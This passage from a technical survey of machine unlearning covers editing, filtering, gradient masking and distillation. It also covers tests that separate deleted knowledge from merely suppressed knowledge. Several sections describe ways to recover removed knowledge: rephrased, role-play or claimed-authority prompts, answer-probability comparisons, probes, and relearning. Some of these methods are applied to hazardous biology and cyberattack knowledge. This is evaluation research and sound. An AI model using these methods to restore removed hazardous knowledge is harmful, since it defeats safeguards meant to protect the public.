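$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\, k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and has the same role as $\Sigma$ in LEACE. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same vector, scaled by

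$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

If this ratio is 0.1 for another mayor's name, that mayor's value moves a tenth as far as Ada's. The damage depends on how much the keys overlap after whitening, which a developer can compute before the edit.

### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

Meng and colleagues edited the layers that causal tracing had identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits could also succeed in other layers, and that the tracing results did not help predict which layer was best to edit. This surprising result left open the possibility that causal tracing had located the facts badly.

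Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on 90% of the questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. They then taught the models the remaining 10% while updating only a random tenth of the value vectors, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. They tried to remove this new knowledge with four methods, changing either the same vectors or a different random tenth.

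Targeting the right location gave no reliable advantage over targeting the wrong one. On a score that combines forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest, negative preference optimisation in the Llama model reached 0.619 in the right location and 0.625 in the wrong one. None of the sixteen comparisons across methods, models and scores came close to statistical significance. With five runs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage but probably not a large one. Lee and colleagues also trained the wrong vectors to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten, and these came about as close as the right vectors did.

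An edit can stop a network from giving an answer without removing what produced it, because one part of a network can cancel another. If one neuron adds 3 to the score of an answer, a developer can remove the 3 or make another neuron subtract 3. The answer disappears either way, but after the second change the original contribution is still in the weights. Testing only the network's answers would not reveal the difference.

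In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) used tests other than causal tracing to find where a model looks up a fact. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to change the sport each gave for 16 or 64 athletes. To choose which layers to edit, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. The model was presumably looking the sport up in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply, so the researchers changed only the neurons in those layers. For comparison, they changed a similar number of weights chosen using causal tracing.

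Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the removed information after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues explain that causal tracing mostly finds the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer, so changing those parts leaves the fact available to any other part that can use it. The retraining result comes from this one task, however, and with a more varied set of facts the models relearned almost nothing whichever layers the researchers had edited.

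*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether removal methods change the weights where knowledge is stored. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers then used existing methods to remove details from three of the groups and checked which weights had changed.

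Their localisation score is the probability that a weight assigned to the removed details changed more than a weight that was not, so 0.5 means the changes were no better aimed than chance. They also built an "oracle" method, which knows the right weights and changes only those. The results for phone numbers in the larger model were:

| Method | Tokens of removed numbers still correct | Tokens of kept details still correct | Change in MMLU score, in points | Localisation score |
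|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME | 29.5% | 70.9% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex, which picks weights by their gradients | 9.9% | 100% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation | 1.1% | 100% | −30.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 11.0% | 100% | −0.4 | 0.911 |

None of the existing methods found the right weights. SimNPO removed the numbers most thoroughly, but the model also lost much of its general knowledge. MemFlex seems to preserve the details it was meant to keep better than it did, because they still ranked highest among the model's outputs even though their probability fell to almost zero. After a short retraining on other people's details, the oracle-treated models leaked the fewest email addresses, and SimNPO matched them on phone numbers and driver's licences.

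LACUNA and the experiment by Lee and colleagues arranged the kept knowledge differently, which may explain why LACUNA seems to contradict the finding that location makes no difference. Lee and colleagues had trained the kept authors into all the weights, so even the right tenth of the weights also served authors who were supposed to stay. In LACUNA, the kept people's details were in other weights from the start, so the oracle could do little damage to them. The oracle also used a different loss from the other three methods, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such definite places.

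The athletes experiment used "location" differently, to mean a stage in the computation. Its lookup layers come before the fact reaches the residual stream, so a change there affects every later part that would use the fact. A developer who only wants different answers can therefore probably ignore location. For a removal that should survive rephrasing and retraining, knowing when the model looks up a fact seems more useful than knowing which weights training changed.

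### Separating knowledge before removing it

If shared representations are the obstacle, a developer can try to pull them apart first. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to the loss that does this:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{2\tau}{B_F B_R} \sum_{i,j} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(z_i, z_i^+) - s(z_i, n_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's representation of a text from the forget set, $z_i^+$ is its representation of a paraphrase of that text, and $n_j$ is its representation of a text from the retain set. $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, and $B_F$ and $B_R$ are the numbers of forget and retain texts in the batch. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the representation of each forget text moves closer to that of its paraphrase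 and further from those of the retain texts.

On TOFU with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, adding this term to SimNPO lowered the variance entanglement score from 20.2 to 5.9 and raised the overall score for forgetting and keeping from 0.774 to 0.813. Tang and Khanna then used a smaller model to test whether the separation itself helped. They separated the representations for 5 passes through the data without trying to remove anything, then ran plain SimNPO for 10. This scored 0.771, compared with 0.734 for 15 passes of SimNPO alone.

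Some of the removal happened in the first stage, though, which roughly halved a measure of how easily the model reproduces the authors' details. The separation also slowed relearning after SimNPO but did not prevent it.

LEACE moves the averages of two groups together so that a linear classifier can't tell them apart. Contrastive separation instead makes the groups as easy to tell apart as possible, so that a removal method can act on one of them. This separation is a problem if the goal is to match the reference model, because there is no reason to expect that model to place the unwanted texts in a distant cluster of their own. On one privacy measure, where 0 means that the removed texts look as familiar as they would to the reference model, the 8-billion-weight model went from −49 with plain SimNPO to +55 with the contrastive term, slightly further from 0 in the other direction.

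A developer can also measure the separation first and decide whether to go ahead. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, find the main directions of each layer's inputs for the forget set and for the retain set. They then subtract from the weights the part of the training change that acts on the forget directions. If each set had only one direction, with an overlap of $k$ between them, the best share to subtract would be

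$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma + \lambda k^2}$$

where $\lambda$ penalises effects on the retain direction and $\gamma$ penalises large changes. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 0$, the share is 91% for an overlap of 0.1 and 11% for an overlap of 0.9. The method works for classes of images and other concepts. It does not work for a random selection of individual records, because they have no direction of their own, and Tang and colleagues can detect this before they change the model. Ada's phone number is in the same position, so the developer should use a method for removing examples.

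### A method for Ada's office and one for biology

Fact editing is better suited than the broader methods to removing the fact that Ada is mayor. RMU would scramble everything the model computes from texts about her, including information about the library she founded. LEACE needs many examples with and without the concept, and "Ada is mayor" is a single fact. The developer could follow Guo and colleagues by training classifiers to predict the offices of many public figures from the activations, finding the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rises, and editing only those layers.

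The edit needs a new answer to replace "mayor". Naming another job would be a false statement about a real person, and a refusal would suggest that there was something to hide. The reference model would respond to Ada's name as it would to an unfamiliar one, so the developer can put invented names into the same prompts and use the model's typical response as the target. An edit based on prompts that give her name may fail when a prompt names only the town and asks who its mayor is, so the developer should include both kinds of prompt in the edit and keep some wordings back for testing.

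For biology, RMU is a reasonable first choice because it works from a sample of texts and has done little damage to unrelated subjects. The difficulty is with texts that belong to both biology and medicine, such as a clinical guide to viral infections. If the same passage is equally common in the forget set and the retain set, the two terms of the loss pull its activations towards different places. The combined loss is lowest at

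$$h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\, h_{w_0}}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the passage's activations end up halfway between the original activations and the meaningless vector, and with $\alpha = 4$, they are a mix of 80% original activations and 20% meaningless vector. Separating the two subjects first would not help with a passage that belongs to both. The developer's choice of $\alpha$ and the retain set determines how much virology doctors can still get from the model, so the safety staff should settle both in their written policy before training starts.

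## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed

If a developer knows before training that a model's knowledge of biology will have to be removed, they can avoid having to search the weights for it afterwards. One option is to keep biology texts out of the training data. Another is to let the model learn from them but control which weights those texts change.

### Filtering the training data

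Filtering the training data produces the reference model, or as close to it as the filter allows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. They first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then screen the rest and keep the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms, 8.4% of the total in the main phase of training.

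The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful texts, but it did not restore any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

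A filtered model can still use what it reads in a prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well, so a filtered chatbot with web search could do the same. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

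Filtering may work less well where harmful and useful skills overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. It also says that developers often don't publish how much data they filter out, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a page of gardening advice as a whole, even if only one sentence is about plant cells. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, which would remove that sentence and keep the rest of the page. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their most thorough version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and never trained the model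 to predict the placeholder.

The largest model trained with token filtering was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was only about 30. Token filtering also didn't make it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble recognising them. After this training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

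In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training against the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then retrained each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion weights, models needed 0.10 million tokens of retraining after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million after filtering with gradient ascent. The filtered model needed only 0.15 million when RMU was applied at the end of training.

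Despite the twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between this figure and the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by picking up their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. Gradient ascent also makes a model relearn more slowly than the reference model would. Safety staff would welcome this, but it goes beyond undoing the effect of the data.

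### Giving biology its own weights

Filters miss some unwanted texts, and the model learns from them. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this by keeping the unwanted texts in the training data and directing what the model learns from them into weights that the developer can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved on it with selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues used to separate biology knowledge in their six models.

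Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which are the parts that carry information from one token to another. They then treated three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
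| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the biology weights to zero. The model still worked because it had already trained without those weights on texts labelled as other subjects. Those texts made up only a tenth of the non-biology text, and the rest was treated as unlabelled.

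Suppose a page of gardening advice explains photosynthesis but isn't labelled as biology. Training on it can change weights other than the biology weights. But the biology weights have already learned from labelled texts, so they respond strongly to the page and contribute much of the model's prediction of it. This leaves less for the other weights to learn, because the training adjustment to the correct token's score shrinks as that token's probability rises. Researchers call this effect absorption.

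Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage into the remaining weights was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model would learn fully from all the text the filter missed. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, Spanish is very easy to tell from English, and the missing labels were chosen at random. A real classifier would mostly miss borderline pages like the gardening advice, which may be harder for the removable weights to absorb.

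### Masking compared with filtering

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The percentages in the table show how much less training an ordinary model would need to match the masked or filtered model, so a higher percentage means that the masked or filtered model lost more.

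| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the training time they saved on general subjects. A model treated with RMU relearned biology after only 13 million tokens. Being worse at learning in general does not fully explain the masked model's resistance. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, it still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one.

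Masking removed the most biology, but it also removed much more medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did. Compared with a model trained without the biology articles, most of the 38% loss is damage. If the developer also wants to remove the biology in medical articles, some of that loss is intended, but we can't tell how much from the table. The models were also too small to test on dangerous knowledge, so these figures measure only how well they predict text.

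Even before the deletion, the masked model was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training, because biology texts could change so few weights. This is a drawback if the developer wants to keep a full version for trusted biologists. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, let the unwanted texts change the shared weights some of the time. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a small module, made of extra neurons in every layer. In a model with 800 million weights, virology texts always changed the virology module and changed the shared weights about half the time.

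The developer can delete any combination of the four modules, so one training run gives sixteen possible models. The researchers tested five of these, which matched five models trained separately on filtered data while using a fifth of the training compute. When half the training data had no labels, their method removed far more knowledge than filtering did. It also worked in models with up to 5 billion weights. However, the researchers tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, far fewer than Shilov and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues note that, on the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size but still knew more than smaller models did. As of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production models.

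### Two students with the same behaviour

Most existing models had no such preparation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether it would be enough to make an ordinary model behave exactly as if it had never learned the unwanted material. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second only on the English. The English-only model, which they call the oracle, was the reference for removing Korean.

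They then trained two students to imitate the oracle on both English and Korean text. One student started from the weights of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Training a model to imitate another in this way is called distillation. For each token, it reduces the difference between the oracle's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

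The sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$ and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It fell almost to zero for both students, so they behaved practically the same as the oracle. Lee and colleagues then retrained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, while the one that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

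A network with two weights shows how this is possible. Let its output be $y = uvx$, where $v$ detects a feature in the input $x$ and $u$ connects the feature to the output. If $u$ is zero, the output is zero for every input, whatever the value of $v$. Now retrain the network to give the output 1 for $x = 1$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - 1)^2$. The gradient is $-v$ for $u$ and zero for $v$, so after one step with learning rate $\epsilon$ the output is

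$$y = \epsilon v^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the output rises to 0.1 if $v$ is 1, but only to 0.001 if $v$ is 0.1. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore relearn at very different speeds if one still has a strong detector for the feature. The student that started from the old weights presumably kept much of the bilingual model's machinery for Korean similarly.

### Distillation into fresh weights

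A developer doesn't have an oracle to imitate, since building one would mean retraining on filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary removal methods to the bilingual model and trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the result. The student learned to behave like the treated model but didn't inherit the weights from which Korean could be recovered. It relearned Korean much more slowly than the treated model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The developer needs to label less than 0.01% of the training data, because the student can learn from unlabelled text. But the result depends on the quality of the first removal. In the arithmetic test, RMU had already reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, and distillation helped it less than a method that had kept accuracy at 80%.

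Training a student from random weights can cost nearly as much as training a new model. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the treated model's weights only partially:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{treated}} + \alpha \beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. They then repaired the damaged model by training it to imitate the treated one. With $\alpha = 0$ there is nothing to repair, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the repair starts from random weights. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. Matching the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data took 60–80% of the compute used for that retraining.

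The trade-off was less favourable when Lee and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the model relearned more slowly than after ordinary removal, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance. They suspect they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training. Distillation is most attractive to developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because they can remove the unwanted knowledge first at little extra cost.

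### Whether removal can be both cheap and robust

One of the researchers later concluded more broadly from these results that removing knowledge robustly with little compute may be an incoherent goal. Because the same weights support many abilities, what people regard as one ability is a consequence of the whole structure the network has learned. Removing it means reorganising that structure, which takes more compute the more of it has to change. Methods that use little compute barely change the weights, so they leave the structure in place, and a short retraining reconnects it to the output. The researcher makes an exception for large models that are truly sparse and fully interpretable, and accepts that hiding an ability may be enough when the threat is mild.

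This explains well why so many methods fail, but "incoherent" is too strong. Shilov and colleagues removed biology by setting a small set of weights to zero and briefly adjusting the outputs, and the model was then as slow to relearn it as one trained on strictly filtered data. Preparing for this removal during training took about 5% of the training compute. Although their model was neither fully interpretable nor unusually sparse, the developer only had to know which weights to delete. Likewise, in the network with two weights, anyone who knows about $v$ can shrink it directly, without retraining.

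The argument is much stronger for a model that has had only ordinary training. But the oracle-matching experiment tested only one way of changing such a model, which was to train its outputs to match an oracle's, and other methods might change the underlying structure. The unwanted material was also half of the training data in the language test. If the effort needed depends on how much has to change, removing a single phone number should take far less than removing Korean. The exception for interpretable models is not yet much use in practice, because a fact depends on many neurons even where single neurons seem readable.

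### Requests that come after training

Filtering and masking require the developer to choose the target before training. This is reasonable for biology, because safety staff can name the dangerous subjects in advance and absorption makes up for some of the pages they fail to label. It doesn't suit Ada, whose request comes when the model is already in use. Her request has to wait for the next training run, and so does the removal of any dangerous subject the developer discovers later.

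*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to separate a subject later, in models whose neurons are divided into experts. Texts on the unwanted subject change only a few chosen experts, while general texts train the original experts to work without the chosen ones. The dangerous knowledge in the original experts then fades. The attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen, so whatever they already contributed to that knowledge remains. The developer also needs a collection of texts on the subject, which makes the method poorly suited to removing what a model learned from a single forum post.

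Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, came closer to what Ada needs. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made every article removable. Each layer had 500 neurons that all articles used and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article used its own 100, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from all the articles, so a fact found in only one article tends to settle in that article's own neurons, where there is less interference. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared neurons. Every article trains these shared neurons, whereas in sharded training, which also separates data in advance, the models cannot learn from each other's shards.

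To remove an article, the researchers stopped using its neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without that article. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

Switching an article's neurons off does not delete what they store. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the article's title could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues note that the developer can instead set the neurons to zero permanently, but about 75,000 other articles use each of them. After $k$ such deletions, the expected share of any remaining article's own neurons that no longer work is

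$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{8000}\right)^k$$

This reaches half after about 55 deletions. A company that receives thousands of requests would need a much larger pool or fewer neurons per article.

In a model trained this way, Ada's number would probably be stored in the forum post's own neurons, and the developer could remove it without having known about it beforehand. Her office appears on forty pages, so it would probably be stored in the shared neurons, and removing any one page's neurons would not erase it. This method can't help with the model the developer already has, but the developer could give every page its own neurons when training the next one.

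## Testing whether information was deleted or only hidden

To remove an article from the models of Ghosal and colleagues, a developer can switch off the article's neurons or set their weights to zero. The model will answer questions about the article the same way in both cases, but only setting the weights to zero deletes anything. Switching the neurons off is suppression, a change that stops a model from showing knowledge its weights still contain. A tester can't tell the two apart from the model's answers alone, and which other tests are possible depends on the tester's access to the model.

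| Test | Access the tester needs | Claim it supports if nothing comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and rephrased questions | A chat window | These prompts do not bring out the knowledge |
| Comparing possible answers | The model's probabilities | The model does not favour the true answer |
| Probes and restoration | The activations | The layers tested do not hold the knowledge in a form the test can use |
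| Relearning | A copy to retrain | The knowledge returns no faster than in a model that never had it |
| Direct inspection | The weights, and a way to read them | The parts that produced the answer are gone |

A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tester may have chosen the wrong prompt, layer or training text.

### Asking in other words

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared a standard test with more persistent questioning. The researchers taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, then tried six removal methods. Two only add something to the prompt, while the other four, including negative preference optimisation and RMU, change the weights.

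The standard test was forget quality, a p-value between 0 and 1 from a statistical test that compares the probabilities the treated model and the reference model assign to true answers relative to false ones. A value near 1 means the test found practically no difference. The two prompt-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 when they were used to hide two authors, and less than 0.01 when they were used to hide twenty authors. With two authors removed, three of the methods that change the weights scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and RMU scored 0.765.

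The researchers then had another language model, which had not learned about the authors, write prompts for the 40 questions about the two removed authors and revise those that failed. Some prompts assigned the treated model a role or claimed special authority. Others restated the question or gave the model a text to complete. A third model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Across the four removal methods, the recovery rate ranged from 72.8% (negative preference optimisation) to 84.3% (RMU), compared with 87.5% for the model before any removal.

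Direct restatements of the questions already recovered 77.5–82.5%, so elaborate prompts were hardly necessary. Much of the gap between the two tests may therefore come from what they measure, since forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers without requiring the model to produce an answer.

The recovery rates are probably too high, though. When a person checked ten of the replies, the automatic decision was right for seven. One of the wrongly judged replies scored 0.739 even though it said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a model that never learned about the authors. In their main example, a model revealed that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses.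 One model said, in almost exactly the words of the training text, that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered only 2.95%, but this figure comes from a different measure, which counts words shared with the expected answer. That measure showed no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, so it may have missed correct answers that used different words or another script.

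An attacker can try many prompts and keep whichever works. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore records a model's highest accuracy over several kinds of prompt. This is sensible, but chance inflates the highest of several scores. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets 25% on average. If it guesses afresh for each of ten kinds of prompt, its highest score will average about 32%. Researchers should therefore also score the reference model by its highest accuracy over the same ten kinds of prompt.

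### Comparing the probabilities of the answers

A model may choose the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test and still assign the right answer a higher probability than the others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for this in public models that other researchers had treated to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. The questions came from WMDP's 1,987-question cybersecurity section. Some treated models scored close to 25% when choosing a letter, no better than guessing.

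The researchers then took away the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the removal. In 14 of the 23 treated models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of these questions.

The letter test measured whether the models would pick the right option, which is easier to disrupt than their knowledge of the answer. But in the second test, a model that knows nothing about cyberattacks could still rank some answers correctly, either from general knowledge of computers or because the wrong answers sound odd. Measuring how often that happens would require a model trained without the cybersecurity texts.

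### Training a new reader for the activations

A tester with access to a model's activations can check whether the knowledge is still present in the layers before the output. This is easiest to see in image classifiers. Most of the network turns an image into a list of features $h$. The final layer gives each class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h$, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

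Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used several methods to make such networks forget a class, such as aeroplanes. They then froze the rest of the network and trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on images of all the classes, including the removed one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the original network recognised 94.0% of images of the class to be removed. Training it to give images of that class random labels reduced this to zero, but the probe still recognised 92.5%.

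This happens because the methods mostly changed how the final layer uses the features. Suppose a network has three classes, with average features of $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and that each class's weights $w_k$ equal its average features. A typical image of the first class gets the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the developer changes the first class's weights to $(-0.8, 0)$, the scores become −0.8, −0.5 and −0.5. The network will never predict the first class for such an image, although the features have not changed.

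Gao and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, gradient ascent reverses the removed class's weights in this way. In most of their experiments, changing only the final layer worked about as well as changing the whole network, by the usual measures.

However, a probe also recognised 77.4% of the images when applied to a network retrained without the class. Features learned from nine classes are useful for the tenth, and the probe itself learns from labelled images of the removed class. Only the difference of about 15 points between 77.4% and 92.5% suggests that the random labels left some information about the class in the network. On a collection with a hundred classes, the probe did better on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%).

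As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose setting each class's final weights to its average features, so that a removal method can't simply misalign the two. The results depended heavily on the removal method they combined this with. In one case, probe accuracy fell to 31.2%, far below the retrained network's. In another, the network still recognised 80.7% of the removed images without a probe, so it had hardly forgotten the class.

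### Putting features back

A probe replaces the part of the network that gives the answer. Restoration instead keeps the treated network's weights and changes its activations to see whether the old answer returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this with twelve methods for removing a class from an image model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to the removed class. For each of these features, they moved the treated model's value $h_{\text{treated}}$ towards and beyond the original model's value $h_{\text{orig}}$:

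$$h_{\text{restored}} = h_{\text{treated}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{treated}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the original value, but Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$. A feature that was 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the treated one is therefore set to 15.5.

The two studies share several methods. For CIFAR-10, these are the percentages of images of the removed class that the models recognised, with restoration at the tenth layer of Jang and colleagues' model:

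| Method | Gao and colleagues, before the probe | With the probe | Jang and colleagues, before restoration | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 96.3 |
| SCRUB, which trains away from the original model's answers | 0.0 | 74.8 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
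| UNSIR, which trains on disruptive noise and then repairs the model | 0.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the removed class, birds, but their result for retraining makes this hard to accept as it stands. The retrained model started from a network already trained on a much larger image collection, and they think its bird features came from there. If so, it doesn't show how a model never trained on birds would behave. The restoration test also adds information about birds from the original model, at many times its normal strength, so some of the test's success could come from that added information.

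A method that resets whole layers and retrains them had a restoration rate of zero. This could mean that the bird features are gone, or that the retrained layers no longer respond to them. A probe on the earlier layers could help determine which.

For a language model, a tester can train a probe to predict a fact, such as an athlete's sport, as Guo and colleagues did to choose which layers to edit. The probe must work on people it wasn't trained on. Otherwise it may just memorise the answers the tester supplied.

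### Measuring how fast knowledge returns

In a relearning test, the tester briefly retrains a copy of the treated model and measures how quickly the removed knowledge comes back. This test can detect differences that no question would reveal. For example, the two students behaved alike but relearned Korean at different speeds. The reference model has to go through the same retraining, because retraining also teaches facts to a model that never knew them.

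The choice of training text matters for the same reason. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger divided the removed facts into two groups, neither of which contained clues to the other, then retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. According to 新智元, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before the removal. The retraining could not have supplied those facts, so they must still have been in the weights, apart from any the model could guess. Guo and colleagues divided their athletes in the same way.

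In 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues took image classifiers that had undergone removal and trained them further, using only the examples meant to be kept. For several removal methods, accuracy on the examples meant to be forgotten rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, whereas a model retrained from scratch without those examples stayed at about 50%. They could predict how well a model would resist relearning by measuring how far removal had moved its weights. This result motivated weight divergence regularisation, which rewards greater distance from the original weights.

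The distance the weights move is a useful warning sign, but it can't define deletion. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, may move the weights a long way without changing any answer or removing any knowledge. By contrast, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge by setting only a small, prepared set of weights to zero. Distance probably predicts relearning because ordinary methods that barely change the weights are unlikely to change the right ones.

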